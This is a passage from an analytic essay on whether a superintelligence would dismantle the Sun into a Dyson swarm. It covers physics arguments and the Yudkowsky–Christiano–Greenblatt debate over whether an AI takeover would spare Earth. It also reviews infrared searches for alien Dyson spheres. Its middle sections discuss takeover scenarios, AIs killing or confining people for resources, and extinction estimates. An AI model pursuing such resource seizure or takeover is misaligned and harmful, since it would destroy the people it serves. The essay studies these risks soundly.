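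Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses a tiny share of what is possible, whereas a catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculated that, by this standard, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By Ord's figures it is worth about 50 million years, and in *The precipice* Ord (2020) accordingly rejects what he calls a "grand strategy of haste".

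Bostrom and Ord were writing about humanity, but the same reasoning applies to the pi machine. If it values every digit equally, no matter when it comes, it should keep preparing as long as another year raises its chance of success by more than about one part in 5 billion. If the first year of preparation raises that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, and each further year helps half as much as the one before, the machine should set out after about 19 years. A patient machine can therefore have good reason to wait and still start very soon by cosmic standards, particularly if it thinks fast enough to finish preparing early. It would wait for millions of years only if it kept finding useful improvements, or if waiting itself made its resources more valuable.

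Bostrom made an exception for people who care only about those already alive, who will die if progress is slow. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this case. If people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 with a superintelligence's medicine, then launching one now raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The urgency in Bostrom's argument comes from people who would die waiting. The pi machine has no one to save, and a machine that did would need medicines long before it needed the Sun's whole output.

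### Waiting for a colder universe

The best-known reason to save resources comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković's *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore claim its resources early, guard them, and lie dormant until each joule allowed more computation. They called this *aestivation*, the word for an animal's dormancy during a hot summer, and offered it as an explanation for why we see no aliens.

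The relevant temperature is that of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. It is now 2.7 kelvin and will keep falling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by radiation that the expansion of the universe produces. Each joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the energy in the Earth's mass would then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now.

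The floor also gives a machine a reason to stop saving energy eventually. If waiting always made energy more valuable, the machine would never use any, but once the temperature stops falling, it gains nothing more by waiting.

After waking, the machine should still work slowly, because computing produces heat. When its own heat determines its temperature, that temperature varies with the fourth root of the power it uses. Using energy at one-sixteenth the rate therefore halves the temperature and doubles the total number of bits it can erase. Slowing down becomes absurd near the coldest possible temperature, because the machine would have to cool for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider about 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, a temperature the background will reach in about 270 billion years. Waiting until then would multiply the number of bits the machine can erase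 by about 270 million instead of 10³⁰. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build reliable hardware that works anywhere near the lowest temperatures.

An aestivating civilisation would still need automatic guards while it slept, to stop newcomers from using up its matter, perhaps by preventing them from launching self-copying probes. If it met an equally strong neighbour, it might threaten to destroy its own resources in an invasion, so that the invader would gain nothing. Aestivation also requires good coordination, since one faction that woke early could use up what everyone else had saved.

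### Why the machine may not need to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the large gain rests on a mistake. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or *entropy*, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues had implicitly assumed that it must go into the background radiation, so that the temperature of the sky sets the price. But the universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and can absorb entropy now. The real resource is *negentropy*, the amount by which the entropy of something falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit, whatever the temperature of the sky. The number of bits a store of matter can erase is

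*N* = (*S*max − *S*) / (*k* ln 2)

where *S* is its entropy now, *S*max the highest entropy it could have with the same energy, and *k* Boltzmann's constant.

An ideal engine could run between two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, that each need 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. It could power bit erasures and put the resulting entropy into the colder block until both blocks reached 250 kelvin. By then it would have erased about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. This number depends on the blocks' temperatures, not the sky's, so a machine that waited a trillion years would get the same result.

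Waiting helps only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used it until it is all at the same temperature. The only temperature difference it can still use is then between that matter and the cooling sky. If the matter is ten times as hot as the sky, waiting until the sky is 1,000 times colder lets the civilisation erase about 1,500 times as many bits as it could by using the difference at once. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it could delay the point at which it has to wait by trapping some of the background radiation in containers and using it as another store.

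Aestivation remains a possible plan for the very distant future, but it no longer gives a machine a good reason to leave the Sun's energy for later. Bennett and colleagues also find an extra incentive for a civilisation to take control of as much of the universe as possible, even the parts that look useless, because keeping its options open would require it to stop negentropy being wasted anywhere.

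There is still a reason to consume slowly, which doesn't depend on a colder sky. Bennett and colleagues note that pushing a computation forward causes a kind of friction, which falls as each step takes longer. But a longer step also leaves more time for errors, which the machine must erase. If a step takes time *t*, it uses up negentropy in proportion to

*a* / *t* + *bt*

where *a* measures the friction and *b* the rate of errors. The best time is √(*a* / *b*). If better hardware made errors 100 times rarer, the best step would take ten times as long and use a tenth as much. This applies when negentropy is scarcer than hardware. *Slysh haloes* (2026) adds that the energy a cold computer saves matters more the longer its owner expects to last, because the savings eventually outweigh the cost of building it.

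The physicist Frank Tipler pictured expanding life very differently, as "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain". Tipler (2007) argues in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that life must turn matter into energy to survive, so any final limit on how much it may convert would doom it. But this doesn't imply that life should convert matter quickly. Tipler himself says that life dies out sooner if it uses up its resources faster, and he relies on the speed of light to slow it down. A machine that could control how fast it used resources wouldn't need that limit.

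### Taking the Sun apart

The Sun is constantly using up hydrogen that a superintelligence might want to save. A Dyson sphere can capture the light this fusion produces, but the superintelligence may have no immediate use for the energy, and storing it all would be difficult. It might do better to stop the fusion and keep the remaining hydrogen for later.

*Star lifting*, an idea David Criswell worked out in 1985, means removing matter from a star. With less weight pressing on its core, the star burns its fuel more slowly. The basic method in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) is to heat gas at the Sun's surface until it moves fast enough to escape. *The Search for Technosignatures* mentions other ways to prolong a star's life, including Hubert Reeves's suggestion of mixing fresh hydrogen into the core, perhaps with nuclear weapons. This mixing might make the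 Sun last ten times as long.

Star lifting could also supply far more energy than sunlight does. Yudkowsky and Soares mention plans to fuse the lifted hydrogen in power plants, and Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole gives off a much larger share of its mass as light.

| Use of the Sun's mass | Share turned into energy |
|---|---|
| Collecting all its light over its lifetime | 0.07% |
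| Fusing nearly all its hydrogen | about 0.5% |
| Dropping it into a black hole | 5.7% |

Jessica Taylor gives a different reason why a superintelligence would want the Sun's mass. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. A reversible computer needn't use up much of that energy as it runs. So a superintelligence would need the Sun mainly as material for computers and much less to power them. Taylor expects it to turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines, fuel and stores of energy within 10,000 years, and calls this a conservative estimate.

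Removing half of the Sun's mass in 10,000 years would take about 1,600 times the Sun's output, and a machine willing to wait would have little reason to go so fast. Lifting one kilogram from the Sun's surface and out of its gravity takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules. Even if the lifters used all the Sun's light with no losses, they would remove a little less than the mass of the Moon each year and need about 16 million years to remove half of the Sun. Fusing the lifted hydrogen could supply the power for the faster schedule, since each kilogram releases enough energy to lift about 3,300 more. But if a tenth of that power became waste heat, the equipment would shine about 160 times as brightly as the Sun.

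The machine might still have a reason to do the work slowly. Over the next 5 billion years, the Sun will radiate energy equivalent to about 110 Earth masses. Removing half of the Sun's gas would take the equivalent of about a third of an Earth mass, and a star half as heavy as the Sun shines less than a tenth as brightly. The machine could store the gas in balls lighter than about 8% of the Sun's mass, which are too small to sustain hydrogen fusion. But 110 Earth masses is only about 0.03% of the Sun's mass. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation able to convert mass into energy loses too little through starlight for this to matter much. A maximiser might save that energy anyway, while a machine with a goal it can fully satisfy probably wouldn't.

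Such a project needs a swarm at first but may not need it for long. *Retaining Earth's Habitability* describes a swarm, made from 0.7% of Mercury's mass, that collects about 1% of the Sun's output to power the lifting. Because the goal is to keep the Earth habitable, the plan removes matter far too slowly to dismantle the Sun. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) finds that a civilisation could turn a Sun-like star into a red dwarf with a tenth of its mass and, by using the rest as fuel later, keep it going for about 50 trillion years. Such a star gives off about a thousandth as much light as the Sun, so most of a full-sized swarm would be unused. A machine that planned this far ahead might therefore build a partial swarm and later abandon it, or build none if it could use fusion power from the start.

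### What impatience changes

So far the machine has valued a digit of pi in a trillion years as much as one today. If it instead discounts the future by 3% a year, a rate some economists use for people, a gain after *t* years is worth 1 / 1.03*ᵗ* of the same gain now.

This makes it use resources early. If results were proportional to the energy used, spreading a store of energy evenly over 1,000 years would be worth only 3.4% as much to it as using the store immediately. Aestivation would not be worthwhile, because even a 10³⁰-fold gain would justify a wait of only about 2,340 years, and the full gain takes 1.4 trillion years.

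But the same discount rate also removes the reasons for many large projects. To this machine, the Sun's whole output 1,000 years from now is worth about as much as three times humanity's present power use today. The same output 3,000 years from now, when Dyson's aliens would finish their sphere, is worth about as much as a trillionth of a watt today. Distant galaxies are worth practically nothing to it, so it has no reason to hurry to reach them.

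Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan for a swarm, however, would retain 40% of its undiscounted value. In general, the machine should keep using energy to build more collectors only if their number doubles in less than about 23 years. If factories take centuries to copy themselves, it should use its energy straight away and never build the sphere. Step 5 therefore works best for a machine that dislikes waiting but will still invest for several decades.

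Impatience can also affect how much risk an agent takes. In his work on when people should launch superintelligence, Bostrom found that a 3% discount rate usually favours waiting longer, because it shrinks the distant benefits compared with the danger of dying soon. But discounting can favour launching earlier if life afterwards would be much better, since every year of waiting postpones the improvement. A machine with a few gigawatts and a chance at the Sun is closer to the second case. At that discount rate, it would accept almost a 3% chance of losing everything to get the Sun a year sooner. A patient machine that wanted the galaxies would accept only about a one in 5 billion chance.

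Sandberg and colleagues suggest that even an impatient mind could save its resources. If it discounted only the time it experienced, it could switch itself off and wake up when its resources were worth more. It would have to trust its guards, though, because a rival that stayed awake could spend all that time looking for a way past them.

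## Whether a superintelligence would leave sunlight for Earth

A superintelligence that captured the Sun's output would also decide what happens to the small share that falls on Earth. Many people doubt that it would bother to take this share. Effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, often argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) to refute that one argument.

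### What $77 is to a billionaire

The refutation needs four premises:

1. At least one superintelligence will want all the sunlight it can get.
2. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce its energy income by a share of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.
3. It won't give up even this much for a goal in which it has no interest.
4. People can't sell it anything worth more to it than the sunlight.

Yudkowsky argues that some AI will be insatiable. He also argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave sunlight for Earth just because it could easily spare it. He compares the superintelligence with Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods billionaire who had about $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He might spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but only if he wanted the cookie.

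Yudkowsky argues here only that the size of the solar system is no substitute for making an AI care about people, which he doesn't claim is impossible. If developers could make it care, the size would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It uses the same figure and also concludes that a superintelligence would not spare the 800 gigawatts unless it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with them. Similarly, most people don't keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, though they could easily afford to.

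The 800 gigawatts cover only what human bodies burn. If crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts of light, still less than a thousandth of Earth's sunlight.

The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair. He would need about $620 billion to give $77 to everyone who might ask, whereas the machine would have only one Earth to spare. People on Earth also already have their sunlight, so they would be asking the machine not to take it away rather than asking for a gift. But neither difference would matter to a machine that cared only about pi. The third premise holds for a completely indifferent agent, so the serious disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would be one.

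### Why people might not be able to pay

Some people expect humans to get their sunlight by trading with the superintelligence. They appeal to David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage*, which implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
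|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but it still saves an hour by making 30 extra buns and trading them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Sylvania saves five hours.

The calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing whatever Freedonia does. If Freedonia could take over Sylvania's land and make more there than it gained from trade, the law of comparative advantage would give it no reason to refrain. Likewise, a superintelligence would compare what people could make for it from a given amount of sunlight with what its own machines could make, and it would be surprising if people made more. Yudkowsky points out that many horses went to glue factories once cars had replaced them, because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

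*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) objects to the wording but accepts the conclusion. In Ricardo's model, each country can refuse to trade and support itself, so neither accepts a deal that makes it worse off. Horses never had this choice, so the law of comparative advantage doesn't apply to them. It wouldn't apply to people either if a superintelligence could take their sunlight or force them to work.

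Even if a superintelligence respected property, people might not earn enough to live. As Econlib notes in an article on AI and jobs, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. People who owned their sunlight could live on it without selling anything. But if they had to buy it, their wages might not cover its price, so trade protects people only if someone already protects their property.

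### The cost of a gap

To keep Earth fully sunlit, the swarm would have to be missing a larger share of its collectors than the share of sunlight that hits Earth, because the collectors move and the Sun isn't a point.

Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to travel faster to stay in orbit. One at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days, so a hole in the swarm there would drift away from Earth by about three degrees a day. The simplest remedy is to leave a clear band all the way round, in the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, the band would have to extend only as far as Earth's radius on either side, as seen from the Sun. The part of a sphere within an angle θ of its equator is sin θ of the whole, so the band's share is

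*R* / *d* ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵,

where *R* is Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun. That is more than 90,000 times the share that hits Earth.

But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Through such a narrow band at Mercury's distance, people on Earth would see only a thin strip of the Sun and get less than 1% of their normal sunlight. The band would have to take up about 0.7% of the sphere to keep the whole Sun in view.

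| Opening in a swarm at Mercury's distance | Share of the sphere |
|---|---|
| Hole that follows Earth, if the Sun were a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hole that follows Earth and shows the whole Sun | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Clear band, if the Sun were a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Clear band that shows the whole Sun | 7 × 10⁻³ |

Most of the light passing through the larger openings would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it. This could bring the lost energy back down towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, but it would require more collectors.

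Keeping a band clear is also harder than it sounds, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice. All the collectors would pass through the band unless a force other than gravity kept them out. They could turn edge-on whenever they were about to shade Earth, or the builder could use a Dyson bubble, whose stationary sails could keep a hole pointed at Earth. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It accepts that a gap could follow Earth, but stresses that this would take effort.

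### Heat without light

A gap could also leave Earth too hot, because the swarm's waste heat would add to the sunlight coming through. The infrared waste heat from a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would bring Earth as much power as sunlight does now, about 1,360 watts per square metre. The swarm could avoid this by sending its energy out of the system in another form, such as the radio waves that Wright mentions.

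If Earth absorbed all the infrared waste heat that reached it from a Dyson sphere around the Sun, it would settle at around 278 kelvin (5 °C). Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), expects the living world to freeze once the Sun is enclosed. By this estimate, it would freeze only if the builder stored the energy or sent the waste heat elsewhere. Plants would die either way, since they can't live on infrared.

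With a gap in the sphere, Earth would get both the sunlight and the infrared. Earth now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and the infrared could add another 340. To radiate all of it away, Earth would have to warm by more than 60 degrees. The infrared would therefore cook Earth unless someone aimed it carefully, according to the supplement.

A builder that wanted to keep Earth habitable could angle its radiators so that most of the heat missed the planet. It could also build farther out. Peters found that only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth continue while keeping solar cells cool enough to work well, though Earth would still need some way to control its temperature. A complete sphere at the distance Peters prefers would have 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance.

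The builder could instead close the swarm completely and light Earth with mirrors or lamps. If lamps turned a third of the energy they used into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Plants use less than half of the energy in sunlight, so lamps designed for them would need less energy, and infrared radiation from the swarm could supply much of the warmth.

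All of this would use little of the energy available to a machine that captured the Sun's whole output. But the machine would need a reason to design it and to maintain it for as long as people lived on Earth.

### How little care would be enough

Even an extremely weak reason could be enough for a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight. The pi machine would do so if it valued the planet's survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its digits. The city machine gets almost nothing from additional energy, so sparing the sunlight would lose it only about 10⁻²⁷ of the value of a perfectly run city.

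Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, made this objection in the discussion below Soares's essay. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. By Ord's estimate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, which is within Christiano's range.

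Christiano argues that at this scale, even tiny preferences matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers, or on respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that created it.

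Christiano also thinks that a machine with messy preferences is more likely to care slightly about people. Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to argue that a machine with a jumble of a hundred goals will probably have one that always needs more energy. But with enough independent goals, the machine would probably also have one that favoured people's survival, and it's hard to accept the reasoning for one goal and reject it for the other. The doubt about whether such goals are independent applies here too, though, and some goals might favour using Earth for something else.

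Soares gave several reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people even though space has abundant energy. The AI could use the Sun and the living world as well. He estimated from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. People might also build a second superintelligence, so killing them could be easier than monitoring them.

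Christiano called the energy a rounding error. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make people harmless with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman agreed, and added that several AI guards for every person would use much less power than human bodies do. This seems right for a superintelligence that already has control, but it's much less clear for an AI that is still fighting for it.

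In reply, Soares stressed that his essay was about an AI that is *utterly* indifferent. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, and he wasn't confident that people would get no future at all. He and Christiano therefore agree about how an indifferent AI would behave, but disagree about how likely such an AI is and what slight care would lead to.

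### Care of the wrong kind

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people in a lasting way is almost as hard as giving it all the right values. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, explains the difficulty using the example of an AI that prefers "free people getting what they want." Such an AI could grant every wish, including the first wish anyone makes for humanity's destruction. It could enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous animals.

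An AI's other preferences would also interfere with any wish to preserve humanity. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit people into something it liked better. Soares therefore doesn't count an AI replacing people with improved copies as survival.

Christiano answers that kindness usually includes noticing when someone hates the help. A person who found that a weaker species regarded their help as no better than death would try something else. If nothing worked, they could leave the species alone. Soares doubts that the AI's version of kindness would include this.

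Soares and Yudkowsky's examples give more reason to doubt that a superintelligence would create a good future than to doubt that it would leave sunlight for Earth. Leaving a planet alone takes much less understanding of human values than satisfying everyone's wishes. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of existing creatures. Such an AI would not want to create humans, but it would avoid harming those already here.

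An AI could care about people and still take their sunlight. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in a shelter would take less, and running copies of their minds on computers might take only a trillionth. An AI that set aside very little for humanity might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter.

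### Bargains and unseen watchers

People might be able to give an indifferent AI a reason to spare them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might prefer a guaranteed few gigawatts to a risky attempt to take the Sun's entire output. These deals work best while people can still withhold payment. After a takeover, no court could enforce the contract, so people would have to rely on the AI's willingness to keep its word.

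Christiano mentions a stranger bargain. People might keep control in some possible futures and lose it in others. Where they kept it, they could run simulations in which an AI believes it has defeated humanity, and reward the AI for treating people kindly. An AI that believed it had won would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations.

If sparing Earth's sunlight means giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, the pi machine should do so whenever the chance that this would save all the rest is above about one in 2 billion. The required chance rises as the watchers offer less, reaching about one in 2,200 if they could offer only a millionth of the machine's resources.

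Other proposals hold that an AI might keep humans alive because aliens could later reward it for doing so, or because of *evidential cooperation*. Here an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents far away will choose, and so cooperates with them without any contact. Soares finds it plausible that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but says evidential cooperation has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it.

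Anyone who offered an AI resources in exchange for human survival would have to prefer that to everything else they could get for the same resources. An AI that worries about unseen watchers can't easily know whether they might reward it for protecting people or for using all the available energy. The possibility of such a trade or of being watched makes an AI somewhat more likely to spare Earth, but nobody can say by how much.

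### The years before the light fades

If AIs with goals their developers didn't intend take over, Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, might be racing one another, or might never get round to such a small priority.

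Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He had earlier estimated a 50% chance that more than 99% of people would die. He calls these low-effort notes, and the figures are guesses. One reader gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AIs would care even a little, mostly because of possible trade with aliens.

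Greenblatt attributes the largest part of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion, which includes boiling the oceans and dismantling Earth as well as blocking the Sun. He adds about 5 points for the takeover itself and 4 for AIs that want to kill or alter people. The takeover accounts for a larger share of the deaths than of the extinction risk, because an AI that wasn't yet secure might find it useful to kill a great many people without killing everyone.

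Christiano puts more weight on conflict. He thinks fighting among AIs is the most likely cause of human deaths, since a few days' lead matters little to civilisation as a whole but could decide a war. He also considers it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate than that a Dyson sphere would kill people. Growing energy use on Earth would make the planet unlivable long before it came close to the Sun's output, which supports his view that climate damage would come first.

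Unlike Greenblatt, John Clark Levin (2026) expects people to fight back, so he thinks they are unlikely to die as a side effect of industry. He predicts that a takeover would cause either relatively few deaths or human extinction.

Sunlight would be one of the last things Earth lost. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan, Earth would hardly dim before the final four years. Anyone still alive by then would have lived for decades with a machine that could have killed them at any time. Their survival would be some evidence that it had a reason to keep them alive, but it might just mean they had not yet been in its way.

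## What the absence of visible Dyson spheres shows

The Dyson-sphere argument applies to any superintelligence, including any that arose around another star long before there were people. Astronomers have searched for the waste heat that Dyson spheres would give off and have not confirmed any. So either superintelligences are rare, or they don't capture their stars' energy, or they capture it in a way that telescopes miss.

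This is a version of the *Fermi paradox*, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Crossing the Galaxy takes little time compared with its age, so a single old civilisation could have spread across all of it by now. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) sets out a plan for colonising a galaxy with self-copying machines. Starting near the centre and travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the machines could reach the whole Milky Way in about 500,000 years if they didn't stop for long at each star.

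### How a search for waste heat works

The temperature of a Dyson sphere determines the wavelengths at which to look for its waste heat. An object at temperature *T*, in kelvin, shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,900 / *T* microns, which is 10 microns for a sphere at 300 kelvin and 29 microns for one at 100 kelvin. Curtis and colleagues give the usual range as 100 kelvin up to the melting point of building materials, which is between 1,000 and 3,000 kelvin. Some astronomers have argued for much colder spheres, which would have to be searched for at longer wavelengths.

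Most searches use data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns. If a red dwarf at 3,500 kelvin had a sphere at 180 kelvin covering a tenth of it, and both were ideal radiators, the sphere would add only about two millionths to the starlight at 3.4 microns. It would be about eight times as bright as the star at 12 microns and about 90 times as bright at 22 microns. Astronomers therefore look for stars that seem ordinary at short wavelengths but are far too bright at long ones.

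Warm dust has the same effect. Young stars have discs of it, and colliding planets can produce more. Most of the work in a search goes into ruling out dust and other natural sources.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

A maximiser that could travel between stars would have no reason to stop at one, so it makes sense to search whole galaxies for signs of one. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used WISE to examine about 100,000 galaxies. None converted more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 emitted enough infrared that they could be converting more than half. Those 50 include Arp 220, where dust around newborn stars explains the infrared emission.

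If three galaxies in every 100,000 were above the 85% level, a survey of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding none, so the true share is probably lower. But the survey provides little evidence about galaxies with spheres around one star in ten, because ordinary dust can absorb that much light. Ivliev takes the result as support for the view that galaxy-wide energy use is rare or absent, but allows that there could be machines that use much less.

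### Seven candidates from five million stars

Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, looks for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They combined WISE data with visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite and near-infrared data from the 2MASS survey. After they removed stars that showed signs of youth or had other problems, seven remained, all red dwarfs, which they labelled A to G. The spheres that best fit the data would have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and cover 7% to 17% of the star.

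Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, added three similar stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. They found that all ten stars have the masses, sizes and temperatures of ordinary mature red dwarfs. Spectra of five show none of the strong hydrogen emission that a young star produces while still drawing in gas. The few red dwarfs known to have this much dust around them do show hydrogen emission, so dust was a poor explanation too.

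Even a real sphere around one of these stars would not quite have matched the argument's prediction. At the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a swarm would go from covering 7% of its star to covering all of it in about two years, so the chance of observing one partly built is tiny. A sphere that had stayed at 7% or 17% would suggest that its builder had stopped. A finished sphere might escape this search, because Gaia observes in visible light and a completely enclosed star would not appear in its catalogue.

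### Where the heat came from

The first clue was radio emission. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves strong enough to detect, but surveys showed radio sources near A, B and G. Sharper observations in 2025 revealed that the source near G is a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre, more than five arcseconds from the star. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, about the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres away.)

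WISE images blur together objects within about six arcseconds of each other at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns. In a *hot dust-obscured galaxy*, thick dust hides a bright central black hole, so the galaxy is faint in visible light and bright at these wavelengths. If such a galaxy lies behind a red dwarf, WISE records the two as a single object that looks like a star with a partial Dyson sphere.

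*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) tested the other nine stars for this. It compared the centre of the infrared light at each wavelength with the star's position. For B, the centre at 12 microns is 2.8 arcseconds from the star but only half an arcsecond from the radio source. For C, it is 3.7 arcseconds from the star and almost on top of a faint galaxy that appears in deeper images. The radio source near A is too close to the star to separate the two. At the two shortest wavelengths, though, A's infrared centre is much further from the star than is usual for 15 similar stars, while at the two longest its offset is ordinary. Only stars D and I showed no clear sign of another object.

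The James Webb Space Telescope then settled two cases, D and E. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports that a galaxy appears about one arcsecond from each star. At 5.6 microns each star supplies around 80% of the light, but at 15 microns D supplies only 2% and E about 10%. The spectra show that the light from D's galaxy left it more than seven billion years ago, and the light from E's galaxy more than four billion years ago.

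The images alone rule out spheres as the source of the heat. A sphere at 180 kelvin around such a faint star would have a radius smaller than the distance from Earth to the Sun. From here it would look less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so Webb couldn't separate it from the star. A second object an arcsecond away must be something else. Wherever the team could separate the star's own light, it matched what an ordinary red dwarf should emit.

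The table shows where the ten stars stood after the July papers.

| Star | Distance in light-years | Share a sphere would cover | Likely source of the infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | Probably a galaxy: radio source about 1 arcsecond away |
| B | 690 | 7% | Strong evidence for a galaxy: radio source at the infrared centre |
| C | 720 | 14% | Strong evidence for a galaxy: faint one at the infrared centre |
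| D | 690 | 16% | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 900 | 8% | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
| F | 860 | 17% | Ambiguous: slight shift at one wavelength, no galaxy visible |
| G | 820 | 13% | Galaxy, identified by radio |
| H | 880 | 10% | Ambiguous: weak signal, probable galaxy nearby |
| I | 550 | 15% | Unknown: very weak signal, no other object found |
| J | 940 | 6% | Ambiguous: two faint objects nearby |

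D's infrared position had shifted less than any other candidate's, but it turned out to have a galaxy behind it. The failure to find anything behind I is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. The lack of radio sources near most of the stars is also weak evidence against background galaxies, since Ren and colleagues found radio counterparts for only 12 of 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies. Korn and colleagues now regard background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten stars. The Webb programme also includes A.

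In 2024, Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that a star has a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was behind them. The same chance gives about 60 cases among all five million stars.

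Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because the search would have rejected many of these galaxies for showing up in visible light. Explaining all seven original candidates would require about one faint, very red galaxy for every two square degrees of sky. That is about 16 times the estimated density of bright hot dust-obscured galaxies, but fainter ones are probably much more common.

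### What finding nothing should change

How much the empty sky counts against the argument depends on how many superintelligences there were to see. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that superintelligences build detectable spheres. Let *q* be the chance that at least one arose in the volume that astronomers searched. If the search would have noticed any sphere, the probability after finding nothing is

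*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)]

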